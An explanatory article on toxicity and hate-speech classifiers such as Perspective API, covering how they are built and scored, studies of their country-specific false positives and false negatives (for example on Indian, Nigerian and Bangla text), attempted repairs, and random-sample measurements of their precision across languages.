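# Toxicity Models Outside the West: Their Errors and the Risk of Imposing Western Standards of Offence

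## What toxicity models do and how they came to be used worldwide

A toxicity model is a computer program that scores or labels text for toxicity, an umbrella term for language that people judge rude, disrespectful, hateful or otherwise harmful. The exact meaning varies from tool to tool. Newspapers run these models on their comment sections, games companies on player chat, and AI developers on the text their systems learn from and the answers those systems give. The best-known models come from American companies, but they score writing by people nearly everywhere. Researchers have found that toxicity models make characteristic mistakes on text from outside the West, such as giving harmless words high scores and missing local insults. Critics also argue that even a model without these mistakes would hold other populations to Western ideas of offence.

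### From a definition to a score

Developers start with a definition of toxicity. They collect texts, often comments from a real website, and give them to annotators, who label each one according to written instructions. Because annotators disagree, several label the same text, and the developers combine their answers into one label. The developers then train a machine-learning program on the labelled texts until its scores resemble the labels. Words and combinations of words raise a text's score because they were common in texts that annotators called toxic, not because anyone wrote a rule against them. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the 2017 post that launched the most widely used of these models, described the model's scores as a measure of similarity to comments that people had already called toxic.

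The score usually lies between 0 and 1. The website's operator picks a threshold and decides whether to delete higher-scoring text, queue it for a human moderator, or warn the writer before the comment is posted.

Suppose a newspaper receives ten comments, four of which a careful reader would call toxic. The model gives those four 0.95, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.30. It gives the six harmless ones 0.85, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. (The 0.85 might be a cheerful obscenity about a football result, and the 0.30 an insult without a single bad word in it.) With the threshold at 0.7 the model flags three comments, two toxic and one harmless. The harmless one is a false positive. The toxic comments at 0.60 and 0.30, which slip through, are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic, here two out of three. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the model flags,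 here two out of four. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | Comments flagged | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 57% | 100% |

No threshold removes both errors, because the model ranks one harmless comment above three of the toxic ones. Two common measures assess the ranking without using a threshold. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Here the model ranks 19 of the 24 possible pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.79. Average precision is the average of the precision at each harmful text, going down the ranked list, and here it is 0.75. On a long list, a random ranking has an average precision of about the share of texts that are harmful. That share is 0.4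 here, but because the list has only ten texts, a random ranking would score higher, about 0.53 on average.

A model can do reasonably well on a test where four comments in ten are toxic and still overwhelm moderators with false alarms on a real platform, because harmful posts are rare on most platforms. At the same threshold of 0.7, the same model would still catch half the toxic posts and flag one harmless post in six. Given 10,000 posts of which 100 were toxic, it would therefore flag 50 toxic posts and 1,650 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to 3%. Its AUC would not change, but its average precision would fall to about 0.27.

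### Toxicity, offence and hate speech

What counts as a false positive depends on what the model is meant to detect, and researchers use several categories. Toxicity is the broadest and mostly concerns manner. It covers rude or unreasonable language, whoever it is aimed at. Offensive language, in many datasets that use the term, covers profanity and insults, including swearing aimed at nobody. Hate speech is narrower and means an attack on people because of a characteristic such as religion, race or gender. In its developer guide, for example, OpenAI classifies hateful content about chess players as harassment rather than hate speech, because they are not a protected group.

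"Shut up, you moron" is toxic and offensive but is not hate speech. Hate speech can also be polite, as in an argument that landlords should turn away tenants of a certain caste. Researchers use the term "implicit hate" for hateful text that contains no slur, profanity or explicit insult. A model trained on labels for rudeness has few cues for detecting it.

Much of the literature treats these targets as interchangeable. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) points out that researchers have put the labels "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive" on what is effectively the same data. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Google's model and finds some that study hate speech or political incivility but measure it with a toxicity score, without mentioning the difference. It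 cites a comparison of the model's scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of incivility. At the best possible threshold, the model's F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model, was 0.33. The low score partly reflects poor performance and partly reflects using the model to measure something it wasn't built to measure, but the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. The same caution applies to any study that reports how badly a toxicity model "misses hate".

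### Perspective API

The Google model is Perspective API, made by Jigsaw, a small unit that began in 2010 as Google Ideas. An API lets one program send requests to another; here, a website sends a comment and gets scores back. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's team and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the video game world. The team concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and built that idea directly into its definition of toxicity.

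Google presented the tool as a way to allow more public discussion. The New York Times tested an early version. Its moderators were reading an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper had only enough staff to open about a tenth of its articles to comments.

According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw created its training data by having crowd workers rate comments, some from the discussion pages of Wikipedia articles, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it.

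The crowd workers labelled comments using a broader definition of toxicity than the one Jigsaw gave the public. On Perspective API's website, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The workers' instructions covered comments that were rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". If two friends trade rude insults over a match and neither is likely to leave, their comments are toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition. The model learned from the workers' labels, so its scores reflect the broader definition.

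The idea that toxicity drives people away is questionable. Hartmann and colleagues point to an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. Some readers leave and others stay for the fight, and a single score averages over both groups. Neither version of the definition specifies whether the reader who leaves is in Lyon or Lagos. The annotators applied their own sense of rudeness, and Jigsaw did not document who they were.

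A Perspective score of 0.8 rather than 0.6 means that the model is more confident that a comment is toxic, not that the comment is worse. That confidence assumes that half of all comments are toxic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset with that balance, and the assumption is false nearly everywhere the model runs. Perspective's documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, said that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" meant that eight people in ten would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading, and found that scores corresponded neither to agreement among annotators nor to the severity of the text.

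None of this slowed adoption, because the service was free, fast and made by Google. In February 2021, Jigsaw (2021) announced that it was handling 500 million requests a day, which Hartmann and colleagues treat as the peak. Customers used the scores in different ways. The gaming platform FACEIT issued warnings and bans based on them, which users could appeal to a human moderator. Cofina, a Portuguese media company, reported that it had cut human moderation by 60%. Coral, a commenting system for news sites, warned commenters before they posted, and in one controlled study 40% of users changed their comment. Jigsaw itself advised against fully automatic moderation because the models would always make some mistakes. Academics also adopted the tool, and AI companies used it to filter and grade language models.

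At the time of that announcement, Perspective worked in six languages, all of them Western European in origin. Jigsaw later replaced its separate models with a single multilingual one, and the list grew to eighteen: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English, usually in Latin letters), Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. Eleven of these are European, while Bengali, Urdu, Turkish, Vietnamese and Swahili are missing. Coverage of the listed languages is also weaker than the list suggests. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes training the multilingual model on 38 million records, heavily skewed towards English. The records came from comments that customers had sent to the service, which Jigsaw had translated into other languages and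 then given to human annotators. Annotators can judge whether a translated comment is rude, but translation is a poor way to collect the insults that speakers of the target language invent.

Outsiders began finding faults soon after the launch. Comments got high scores merely for containing words like "gay" or "black", and Jigsaw's own researchers reported that the model rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. They tried to fix this by adding harmless sentences with the same identity words to the training data. Later work found that the model scored African-American English too high, and that it both flagged harmless Indian text and missed toxic Indian text. These findings are hard to compare over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a log of the changes or letting users stay on a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers ran a standard set of test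 sentences through a later version, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and offers customers no direct help in migrating. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can still do some research on the model, but they won't be able to test it on new sentences.

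### What is replacing it

The nearest equivalent is the moderation endpoint, a scoring service that an AI company runs alongside its other products. OpenAI's is free, as Perspective was. Its current model dates from September 2024, and in November 2026 OpenAI was still directing developers to it, with sample code for GPT-6.2 Astra. The service returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence, but no general toxicity score. The definition of hate covers caste as well as race and religion, which matters in South Asia. Customers cannot alter the categories or keep the model from changing. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading it and tells developers that they may need to reset their thresholds.

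*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that OpenAI's new model improved on the previous one in 98% of the forty languages tested. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times the old result), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). Gains this large are possible only because the old results were very low. OpenAI's list of languages in which the new model beat the old one's performance in English includes Spanish, Vietnamese, Chinese and Indonesian, but none of these three Indian languages.

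Guard models, a separate line of work, are language models trained to judge whether a request to an AI system, or an answer from one, is unsafe. The usual examples are Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, which Hartmann and colleagues count among the existing alternatives in 2026. Anyone can download them and keep a fixed copy. The user supplies the text along with a written policy defining harm, so a forum in Jakarta could, in principle, write its own policy.

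A general language model can do the same job if given a policy, a post and an instruction to compare them. *Google Perspective API*, a support page for the widely used forum software Discourse, documents a shift to this approach. After the closure notice, staff recommended the company's AI plugin, which they considered more flexible and cheaper.

Older types of classifier are also still in use. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so Jigsaw's idea of toxicity remains in use even after Perspective ends. Detoxify covers seven languages, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent.

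The biggest change is that the definition of toxicity is now written down. Perspective's was implicit in the labels of anonymous crowd workers, whereas a guard model or a general one applies a written policy, and whoever writes the policy chooses the definition, as Hartmann and colleagues observe. This is more open, though perhaps less so than it looks. If a policy forbids "insults to religious figures", the model still has to classify what is an insult, and it does so based on its training text.

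### What "Western" covers

In this debate "Western" refers to Europe, the United States, Canada and Australasia. The term only roughly describes where a toxicity model's standards come from, and much of the evidence points more narrowly to the United States. Rieder and Skop quote the media scholar Sarah Roberts, who argues that platforms have built American mores and law into their technology, and the New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments to learn from. But Le Monde and El País were also partners, and because the annotators are undocumented, nobody outside Jigsaw can establish whose standards the main model learned.

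The errors also occur within the West. Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and it misjudges African-American English, which is spoken in the country where Perspective was built. The term "non-Western" covers Japan, Nigeria and Brazil, which have little in common beyond being excluded from the West. Berezin and colleagues mention that honorifics, caste-marked language and disrespect towards elders can cause grave offence in some societies without any profanity, but none of these is common to the whole non-Western world.

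English, Spanish, Portuguese and French have large numbers of speakers outside the West, and a model that lists "English" among its languages will receive comments from Delhi and Lagos as well as Chicago. Comparing Western and non-Western comments within one language therefore gives a clearer result than comparing across languages, because it removes differences in vocabulary coverage and translation.

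## How errors tied to a country were found in a toxicity model

In 2021, Perspective gave the sentence "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74. A Tamilian is a person from Tamil Nadu, a state in southern India. The same sentence with "Californian" scored 0.17. Perspective also gave a Hindi insult 0.10, while the equivalent insult in English scored 0.97. A website that flagged comments scoring above 0.7 would have flagged the harmless remark about being Tamilian and let the Hindi insult through.

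Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021) published both pairs in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* and called mistakes of this kind cross-geographic errors. These are false positives or false negatives that recur because of the words, topics or language varieties of a particular country or region. A model makes such an error if it repeatedly raises the scores of sentences because they contain the word "Tamilian", whereas happening to misjudge one comment from Chennai is an ordinary mistake.

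The pairs demonstrate errors but don't measure how common they are. Anyone with access to the service could type in place names until one scored badly, and the pair doesn't show how many other words behave like "Tamilian", or why this one does. Perhaps the training comments mentioned Indians mostly in hostile exchanges, or perhaps "You are a ...!" is such a common way to begin an insult that any unfamiliar noun scores high there. The Hindi result reflects a gap in coverage. Perspective did not yet support Hindi in early 2021, so a model trained on another language, presumably English, was scoring a word that had rarely or never appeared in its training data. This explanation makes little difference to an Indian user who receives the insult in the middle of an English sentence.

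At the time, researchers mostly looked for bias where they already had a list of group names or a set of labelled examples, and few of either existed for places outside the West. Ghosh and colleagues wanted to find the words associated with bias without knowing them in advance.

### Finding the suspect words

The researchers took 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and used Perspective's scores to separate the toxic ones from the rest. The method is "weakly supervised", which here means that it uses the model's own scores in place of human labels. Within each country, they then looked for words that were more common in the high-scoring tweets than in the others.

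Simply dividing one rate by the other gives silly results, because rare words produce enormous ratios by chance. Ghosh and colleagues used a statistic called log-odds with a prior, which guards against this. Suppose that the high-scoring tweets from one country contain a million words and the remaining tweets nine million. The prior works like an extra million words of average text added to each pile, in which every word appears at its usual rate. The standard form of the statistic takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two adjusted rates and divides it by its standard error, √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the word's two counts including the prior. For two invented words, the calculation goes like this:

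| | Common word | Rare misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count in high-scoring tweets | 200 | 3 |
| Count in other tweets | 600 | 1 |
| Ratio of rates without the prior | 3 | 27 |
| Ratio of rates with the prior | 2.1 | 12 |
| Logarithm of that ratio | 0.72 | 2.50 |
| Logarithm divided by standard error | 10.2 | 2.5 |

The misspelling has the larger ratio even with the prior, but the common word is far ahead in the last row because 800 occurrences are much better evidence than four.

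Ghosh and colleagues then kept the words that were specific to one country. A word that turns up in high-scoring tweets in Pakistan but not in Ghana may help to find errors tied to a country, but an English swear word that turns up in such tweets everywhere does not.

This search finds false positives better than false negatives. An insult that Perspective scores at 0.10 gets onto the list only if people tend to use it alongside words that Perspective scores highly. If they use it alone or with other Hindi insults, those tweets get low scores and the word looks harmless. The search is therefore least likely to find the insults that the model misses most completely.

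### Does the word raise the score?

A word can be common in high-scoring tweets without affecting the score. People swear at politicians, for example, so a politician's name often appears near swearing. Ghosh and colleagues used word-substitution testing to find out which words affected the score by themselves. They put each word into the same set of sentences and recorded how the score changed. Since the rest of the sentence stayed the same, any change came from the new word.

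Ghosh and colleagues added words to 33 template sentences, each with its own base score. If a template scores 0.10 and adding a word raises it to 0.45, the word's effect in that template is 0.35. Using many templates matters because a word's effect depends on the sentence. A noun in "You are a ...!" may score high because of the accusing tone, and a template that already scores 0.90 can rise by at most 0.10. The researchers then sorted the words into four clusters by how they changed the scores.

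The clusters describe the model's behaviour and nothing else. Whether that behaviour is wrong depends on a judgement about the word, so Ghosh and colleagues classify words on two axes. One is whether the word causes the high score or merely accompanies it. The other is whether the word ought to raise the score. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, calls these axes descriptive and prescriptive. Together they give four cells:

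| | Ought to raise the score | Ought not to raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes a high score** | The English insult scored at 0.97 (correct) | "Tamilian" (a source of false positives) |
| **Merely accompanies high scores** | The Hindi insult scored at 0.10 (a source of false negatives) | "Indian" (correct) |

Only the cells with "Tamilian" and the Hindi insult contain errors. They need opposite corrections, because the model treats "Tamilian" as a sign of toxicity and fails to recognise the insult as toxic. A website that raises its threshold to protect people who mention Tamil Nadu will let even more Hindi abuse through.

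Ghosh and colleagues use "Indian" as an example of correct behaviour, meaning a word that appears in high-scoring tweets without causing their high scores. In their own template results, however, "indian" belongs to a cluster of words that do raise the score. This doesn't invalidate the classification, but it shows how hard it is to guess a word's cell by looking at it, even for the people who built the test.

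The prescriptive axis also involves harder judgements than a two-way table suggests. "Tamilian" is clearly not an insult. "Congi", the survey's Indian example of a word that a model ought to learn, is a derogatory term connected with the Indian National Congress, a political party. Indians themselves could reasonably disagree about whether jeering at a party's supporters is toxicity or ordinary politics, and testing with templates can't resolve that disagreement.

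### Asking people in the countries

For the prescriptive axis, Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 raters per country and collected five ratings for each of 250 words, to test whether the words that raised the model's score were offensive to people there. They recruited nobody in Jamaica, so no local raters checked the Jamaican words. Overall, the clusters agreed with the raters' judgements of which words were offensive.

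Nigeria was the only country where the ratings did not fit the pattern, and the study's data can't show why. The clusters might describe Nigerian usage badly, the raters might have been unusual, or the result might be noise, since each word got only five ratings. If raters simply answered yes or no, a word that 30% of a country's people found offensive would still get a majority of "offensive" answers from five random raters about 16% of the time. Averaging over a whole cluster removes much of this noise, but it can't correct for raters who consistently differ from the rest of the population.

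Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote, where they say that their Indian raters may over-represent the views of upper-caste and middle-class people. Caste is an inherited social rank, and the people best placed to recognise a caste insult are those it is aimed at. If few of these people were among the 25 raters, the group may have judged some of the most harmful words inoffensive. The raters also judged words in isolation, which is reasonable for "Tamilian" but less so for a word that friends use affectionately and strangers use as abuse.

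There is strong evidence that Perspective's scores depended on words in ways that varied by country, because the template test measures this directly. But the claim that a particular word *should* have scored differently rests on a small number of raters, and there were none for Jamaica.

### Why the repairs failed

The training data was the obvious possible cause, since the words might have appeared mostly in toxic comments. Outsiders couldn't retrain Perspective, so Ghosh and colleagues built a substitute. They started from DistilBERT, a small language model that had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text (a stage called pretraining), and trained it to detect toxicity using comments that Jigsaw had published with human labels.

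They then tried changing the labelled comments in three ways. They deleted the suspect words so that the model could not connect them with the toxic label. They also tried replacing the words with others, and rebalancing the data so that the words were no longer unusually common in toxic comments. None of these changes got rid of the bias.

The failure of deletion is the most informative result. If a model has never seen a word in its labelled examples and still raises the score when the word appears, the labels for that word can't be the cause. The likely source is pretraining. The general text may have used the word in hostile contexts, and the model kept the association. Or the model may have learned in pretraining that the word resembles others, such as the names of other nationalities and religions, and applied to it what it learned about them from the labelled comments. In the second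 case the labelled data still contributes, but deleting a list of words would never be enough, because similar words remain. The experiments, which Ghosh and colleagues call preliminary, don't show which explanation is right. They also tested DistilBERT, not Perspective's own model.

A later experiment offers some support for the pretraining explanation. In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) took sentences containing Indian identity terms from an English-language corpus and swapped one term for another, so that "Gujarati people love food" became "Kashmiri people love food". They then scored the sentences with a DistilBERT model trained to judge whether text is positive or negative. The terms "Dalit", for people at the bottom of the caste order, and "OBC", for the official category Other Backward Classes, made the scores more negative. Among regional terms,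 those for Mizoram and Telangana had some of the most negative effects, and those for Rajasthan and Gujarat some of the most positive.

That model's labelled training data consisted of sentences from film reviews, which can't have mentioned Mizoram or scheduled castes often. The associations probably came from elsewhere, most likely from pretraining. The results warrant caution, though, because a negative sentence isn't necessarily toxic and the regional comparison used only about ten sentences per term. "Hindu" also lowered the scores, although Hindus are India's majority, so the model's associations don't simply follow social disadvantage.

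Other repairs have done better, at least for the groups that researchers in the West usually study. The earlier attempt by Jigsaw's researchers to protect words like "gay" added harmless sentences from Wikipedia, matched to the lengths at which the words tended to appear in toxic comments. According to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, this reduced false positives without making the false negatives more uneven across groups, although the evidence came from artificial test sentences. Another approach changes the training process itself. During training, a model tries to minimise a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Researchers can add a penalty for relying on particular words:

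loss = prediction error + α × (sum of squared importance of the listed words)

The importance of a word is the weight the model gives it when scoring a sentence, and α sets how severe the penalty is. The penalty also lowered false positives. Another method trained a deliberately crude model to learn the word-based shortcuts so that a second model could learn other patterns. It cut false positives but somewhat reduced overall accuracy.

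These methods need a list of words to protect, or a substitute for one. The search through 73 million tweets could help here, even though the 2021 repairs failed, because a developer who has never heard of Mizoram won't put it on the list. The survey warns that replacing words can shift the bias elsewhere. In one method, the developers replaced "black" with the more general "color" but didn't check what the model then learned about "color". The survey also warns that a toxicity model can't be made less biased than the pretrained model underneath it without repairing that model too.

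Jigsaw's next model shows how much error can remain after a repair. Lees and colleagues tried to correct the model by adding harmless sentences, then tested it on about two million template sentences in twelve languages, written with the help of native speakers. One measure they calculated for each identity term was the chance that the model would rank a toxic sentence without the term above a harmless sentence with it. For words meaning "homosexual" in Korean and Japanese, the figure was 0.5 or lower, no better than guessing. Their published charts match each term with its English counterpart, which makes languages easier to compare but leaves out any identity that English has no word for.

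Large language models allow an easier repair, because the prompt can state where a post comes from. *Hate Personified* (2024) reports that such geographical cues clearly increased the models' agreement with human labels of hate speech. The pattern held when the prompts were in other languages, though agreement was lower overall. Since platforms often already know a user's country, the cue is easy to add. But higher average agreement doesn't show that words like "Tamilian" have stopped raising the score. Checking that would require a separate substitution test.

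### What single words leave out

The 2021 method tests one word at a time, in tweets that were mostly in English. It can't detect an insult made from several harmless words, or a sentence whose grammar causes the model to make an error, and it provides little evidence of how the model treats people who write in Hindi, Urdu or Tagalog. It also can't show how many posts the model gets wrong, even when it shows that a word raises the score by 0.35. Measuring that error rate requires labelled samples of what people actually write.

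In *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Lwowski, Rad and Rios addressed that last problem by collecting more than 14,000 examples from 15 cities to compare how classifiers performed in each. Nobody appears to have repeated the full search and template test on a later version of Perspective, and doing so will be impossible once the service closes. In their 2026 review of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues still used the 2021 Hindi pair as an example of geographical bias, although Jigsaw had since added Hindi and retrained the model.

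Later researchers extended the test to things the original left out, such as script. Many Hindi speakers write Hindi in Latin letters, or switch between alphabets within a sentence. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a set of test sentences for this kind of writing, has 310 cases of hate in romanised Hindi and 160 in which only the slur appears in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. Other cases have English words in Devanagari. A model that detects a slur in one script but misses it in another has learned a string of characters rather than the word. Jigsaw's own measurements suggest that Perspective was weak here. On mixed-language comments from the service's traffic, Lees and colleagues found that the old system had an AUC of 0.72, against 0.90 for the larger version of its replacement. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the old system, which didn't support all the languages involved and fell back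 on English when it had no suitable model.

Dialect is harder to test because there is no single word to swap. Bhatt and colleagues used 266 sentences containing grammatical features of Indian English, each paired with an equivalent that lacked the feature. Their sentiment model scored "I was there yesterday only", where "only" adds emphasis, lower than its equivalent, and "my father, he works for a solar company" higher than its equivalent. Across the 266 sentences, the features affected the model's scores but did not consistently raise or lower them.

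In the same study, Bhatt and colleagues compared gender stereotypes in two pretrained models, one of them trained on much more Indian text. The Indian-focused model looked less biased when tested with American first names, but a test with Indian names showed that it had learned more stereotypes about them, apparently because it was better at recognising those names. A substitution test that uses Western words can therefore find little bias when the model knows those words least well.

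Other moderation services also rely on identity words, as Perspective does. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, and used word substitution among other tests. The services often depended on terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people and missed hateful content that avoided explicit terms. The audit covered English and groups prominent in Western debates, so it shows that the problem is widespread but not which Indian or Nigerian words trigger it.

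Another kind of test keeps the word the same but changes how it is used. HateCheck, a collection of English test cases, includes the same slur in an attack and in a statement of solidarity by people who have reclaimed it. The four models tested, two of them commercial services, correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed uses. They had almost no trouble with harmless profanity, probably because training data contains plenty of harmless swearing but very little reclaimed language.

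Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, applied tests of this kind to five open systems in eleven languages, including two current multilingual guard models. They measured how well each system ranked harmful sentences above their harmless look-alikes and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. Sabadin and colleagues argue that false positives and false negatives both occur because systems judge harm by vocabulary and surface form rather than by what a message does.

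This fits the two pairs of scores from 2021 well, since "Tamilian" resembled something in the training data and scored high, while the Hindi insult resembled nothing in it and scored low. But Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence they gathered for the two errors comes from different populations. False positives are best documented for dialects of English, and false negatives for languages with little training data. In their own tests, only one system made both errors most often in the same language. Their proposed remedy, a system that recognises acts such as threatening or isolating someone, remains a hypothesis.

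Large language models that rate insults also seem to depend partly on surface cues. Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, asked five native speakers of Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, to rate the severity of 100 derogatory expressions from 1 to 5, and then had five language models do the same. The speakers' ratings averaged 2.99 and the models' 3.88. The models over-rated some mild slang by as much as four points, the largest error possible on the scale, and under-rated some threats by two. Anatomical words raised the models' ratings, but threats made up of ordinary words did not.

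Habib and colleagues attribute this to safety training based on Western, English-centred ideas of hate speech. Their severity test can't establish that, because it included no English expressions for comparison, and a model that overreacts to anatomical slang in Bangla might do so in English too. Every expression on the list was also derogatory, so the test doesn't show how the models treat harmless words like "Tamilian". The models were mostly small and cheap, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may do better. The ranking is still the more worrying result, because the models' order of severity agreed only moderately with the speakers' (a correlation of about 0.60), and changing the threshold can't fix that.

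## How large the errors are and which languages and countries bear them

To measure how often users encounter such errors on a real platform, researchers must pay people to label a random sample of posts, then compare those labels with the model's scores. Few teams do this because the labellers spend nearly all their time on inoffensive posts.

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took random samples of the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and another 20,000 each for the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, where people tweet mostly in English. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was final. Unlike many definitions of hate speech, the paper's definition also covered attacks on people for their political allegiance, so a German tweet calling the Greens vermin counted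 as hateful.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were far more common, outnumbering hateful ones by 2.5 to one in French and 19 to one in Portuguese.

The researchers then tested models available to any website. They used Perspective's score for attacks on identity, which comes closest to hate speech, and up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language or country. They also gave two small general language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, a short instruction to label each post as hateful or not. Average precision (100% for a perfect ranking) was 87.2% on HateCheck's artificial sentences, 40% on the data sets that academics normally use, and 9.4% on the random tweets. Academic data sets overstate the models' performance because researchers usually collect posts by searching for slurs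 and contentious topics, which makes hate common and leaves out most ordinary conversation.

The 9.4% is an average over every kind of model, including the general language models, which mostly did badly. The best model in each sample did better, about 20% on average:

| Sample | Best model | Average precision | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Perspective | 37.7% | ±6.0 |
| Spanish | Perspective | 34.1% | ±6.2 |
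| German | Open German classifier | 19.3% | ±5.0 |
| Portuguese | Perspective | 14.5% | ±6.9 |
| Indonesian | Perspective | 11.1% | ±5.9 |
| Arabic | Perspective | 10.2% | ±5.6 |
| English | Perspective | 10.1% | ±3.5 |
| Turkish | Perspective | 6.5% | ±3.8 |
| India | Perspective | 42.9% | ±5.8 |
| Nigeria | Open Nigerian classifier | 30.9% | ±1.3 |
| United States | Perspective | 12.3% | ±3.4 |
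| Kenya | Perspective | 9.1% | ±6.1 |

The models do better on the five European languages, which average 23.1%, than on the other three, which average 9.3%. But several rows don't fit a simple split between the West and everywhere else. English, the most researched language, scores about the same as Arabic and Indonesian. French and Spanish account for most of the gap, and without them the European average drops to 14.6%. The scores for European languages also aren't specific to Europe, because these languages have many speakers elsewhere and the samples were worldwide. All three Spanish annotators came from Mexico. Turkish scores lowest, but Perspective never officially supported it.

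The country samples fit even worse, since India comes far ahead of the United States. Nigeria does too, but its 30.9% comes from a classifier that Tonneau and others had earlier trained on Nigerian tweets, and the annotators' instructions drew partly on the same definition of hate. Perspective scored 8.6% on the Nigerian sample. A Nigerian newspaper that relied on Perspective would therefore have been about as badly off as a Kenyan one, and possibly worse off than an American one.

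Some of these figures are shaky. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, so a few of them could change its score by several points. The Nigerian classifier's margin looks implausibly small, given that Perspective's margin on the same tweets was 6.5 points.

### How rarity lowers the scores

India's lead doesn't necessarily mean that Perspective is better at telling hateful Indian tweets from harmless ones. Hate was more than three times as common in the Indian sample as in the American one, and that alone raises precision:

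precision = (recall × share hateful) / (recall × share hateful + false-positive rate × share harmless)

Take a model that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and run it on 10,000 posts from each of two places:

| | Place where 0.3% of posts are hateful | Place where 1.7% of posts are hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 30 | 170 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 24 | 136 |
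| Harmless posts flagged | about 499 | about 492 |
| Precision | 5% | 22% |

The model performs equally well in both places, but moderators must review about twenty false alarms for every hateful post they find in the first, and fewer than four in the second.

Average precision has the same weakness because it averages the precision at different points down the ranked list. In India, a precision of 42.9% means 1.33 false alarms for every hit. If hateful tweets were as rare there as in the American sample (0.5%), there would be 3.4 times as many harmless tweets for each hateful one, giving roughly 4.6 false alarms per hit and a precision of about 18%. This calculation treats the average as a single point on the list, and repeating it for every point could only give a higher figure. The difference in rarity therefore explains at most about four-fifths of India's lead over the United States.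 The remaining lead is modest and the margins of error are wide for both countries, but there is no sign that the model works better for Americans.

The share of all hateful tweets found in the top-scoring tenth depends much less on how rare hate is. A random ranking would put 10% of them there. Tonneau and colleagues found 70% to 90% in most samples but only 40% in Turkish. Turkish speakers clearly fare badly by this measure, but a general disadvantage for the non-Western samples is much harder to see.

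### What the hate is about

Tonneau and colleagues also suggest that the differences arise because researchers have studied the wrong kinds of hate. In the Indian sample, 41% of the hate concerned religion, mostly attacks on Muslims, and data sets built in India focus heavily on religion and caste. In the English and American samples, much of the hate was political, which English-language data sets largely neglect.

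To test this, the team compared the share of academic data sets devoted to each target of hate with the share of actual hate aimed at that target in each sample. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. If 80% of data sets were about race and 20% about politics, while real hate had those proportions reversed, the similarity would be 0.47. Across the twelve samples, average precision tended to be higher when the match was better (a correlation of 0.76).

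Having more labelled data showed no such benefit. The correlation between the amount of labelled data and performance was −0.47, which could easily be chance. English had about 590,000 labelled texts and Arabic 464,000, and both scored about 10%, while French had 18,000 and scored 37.7%.

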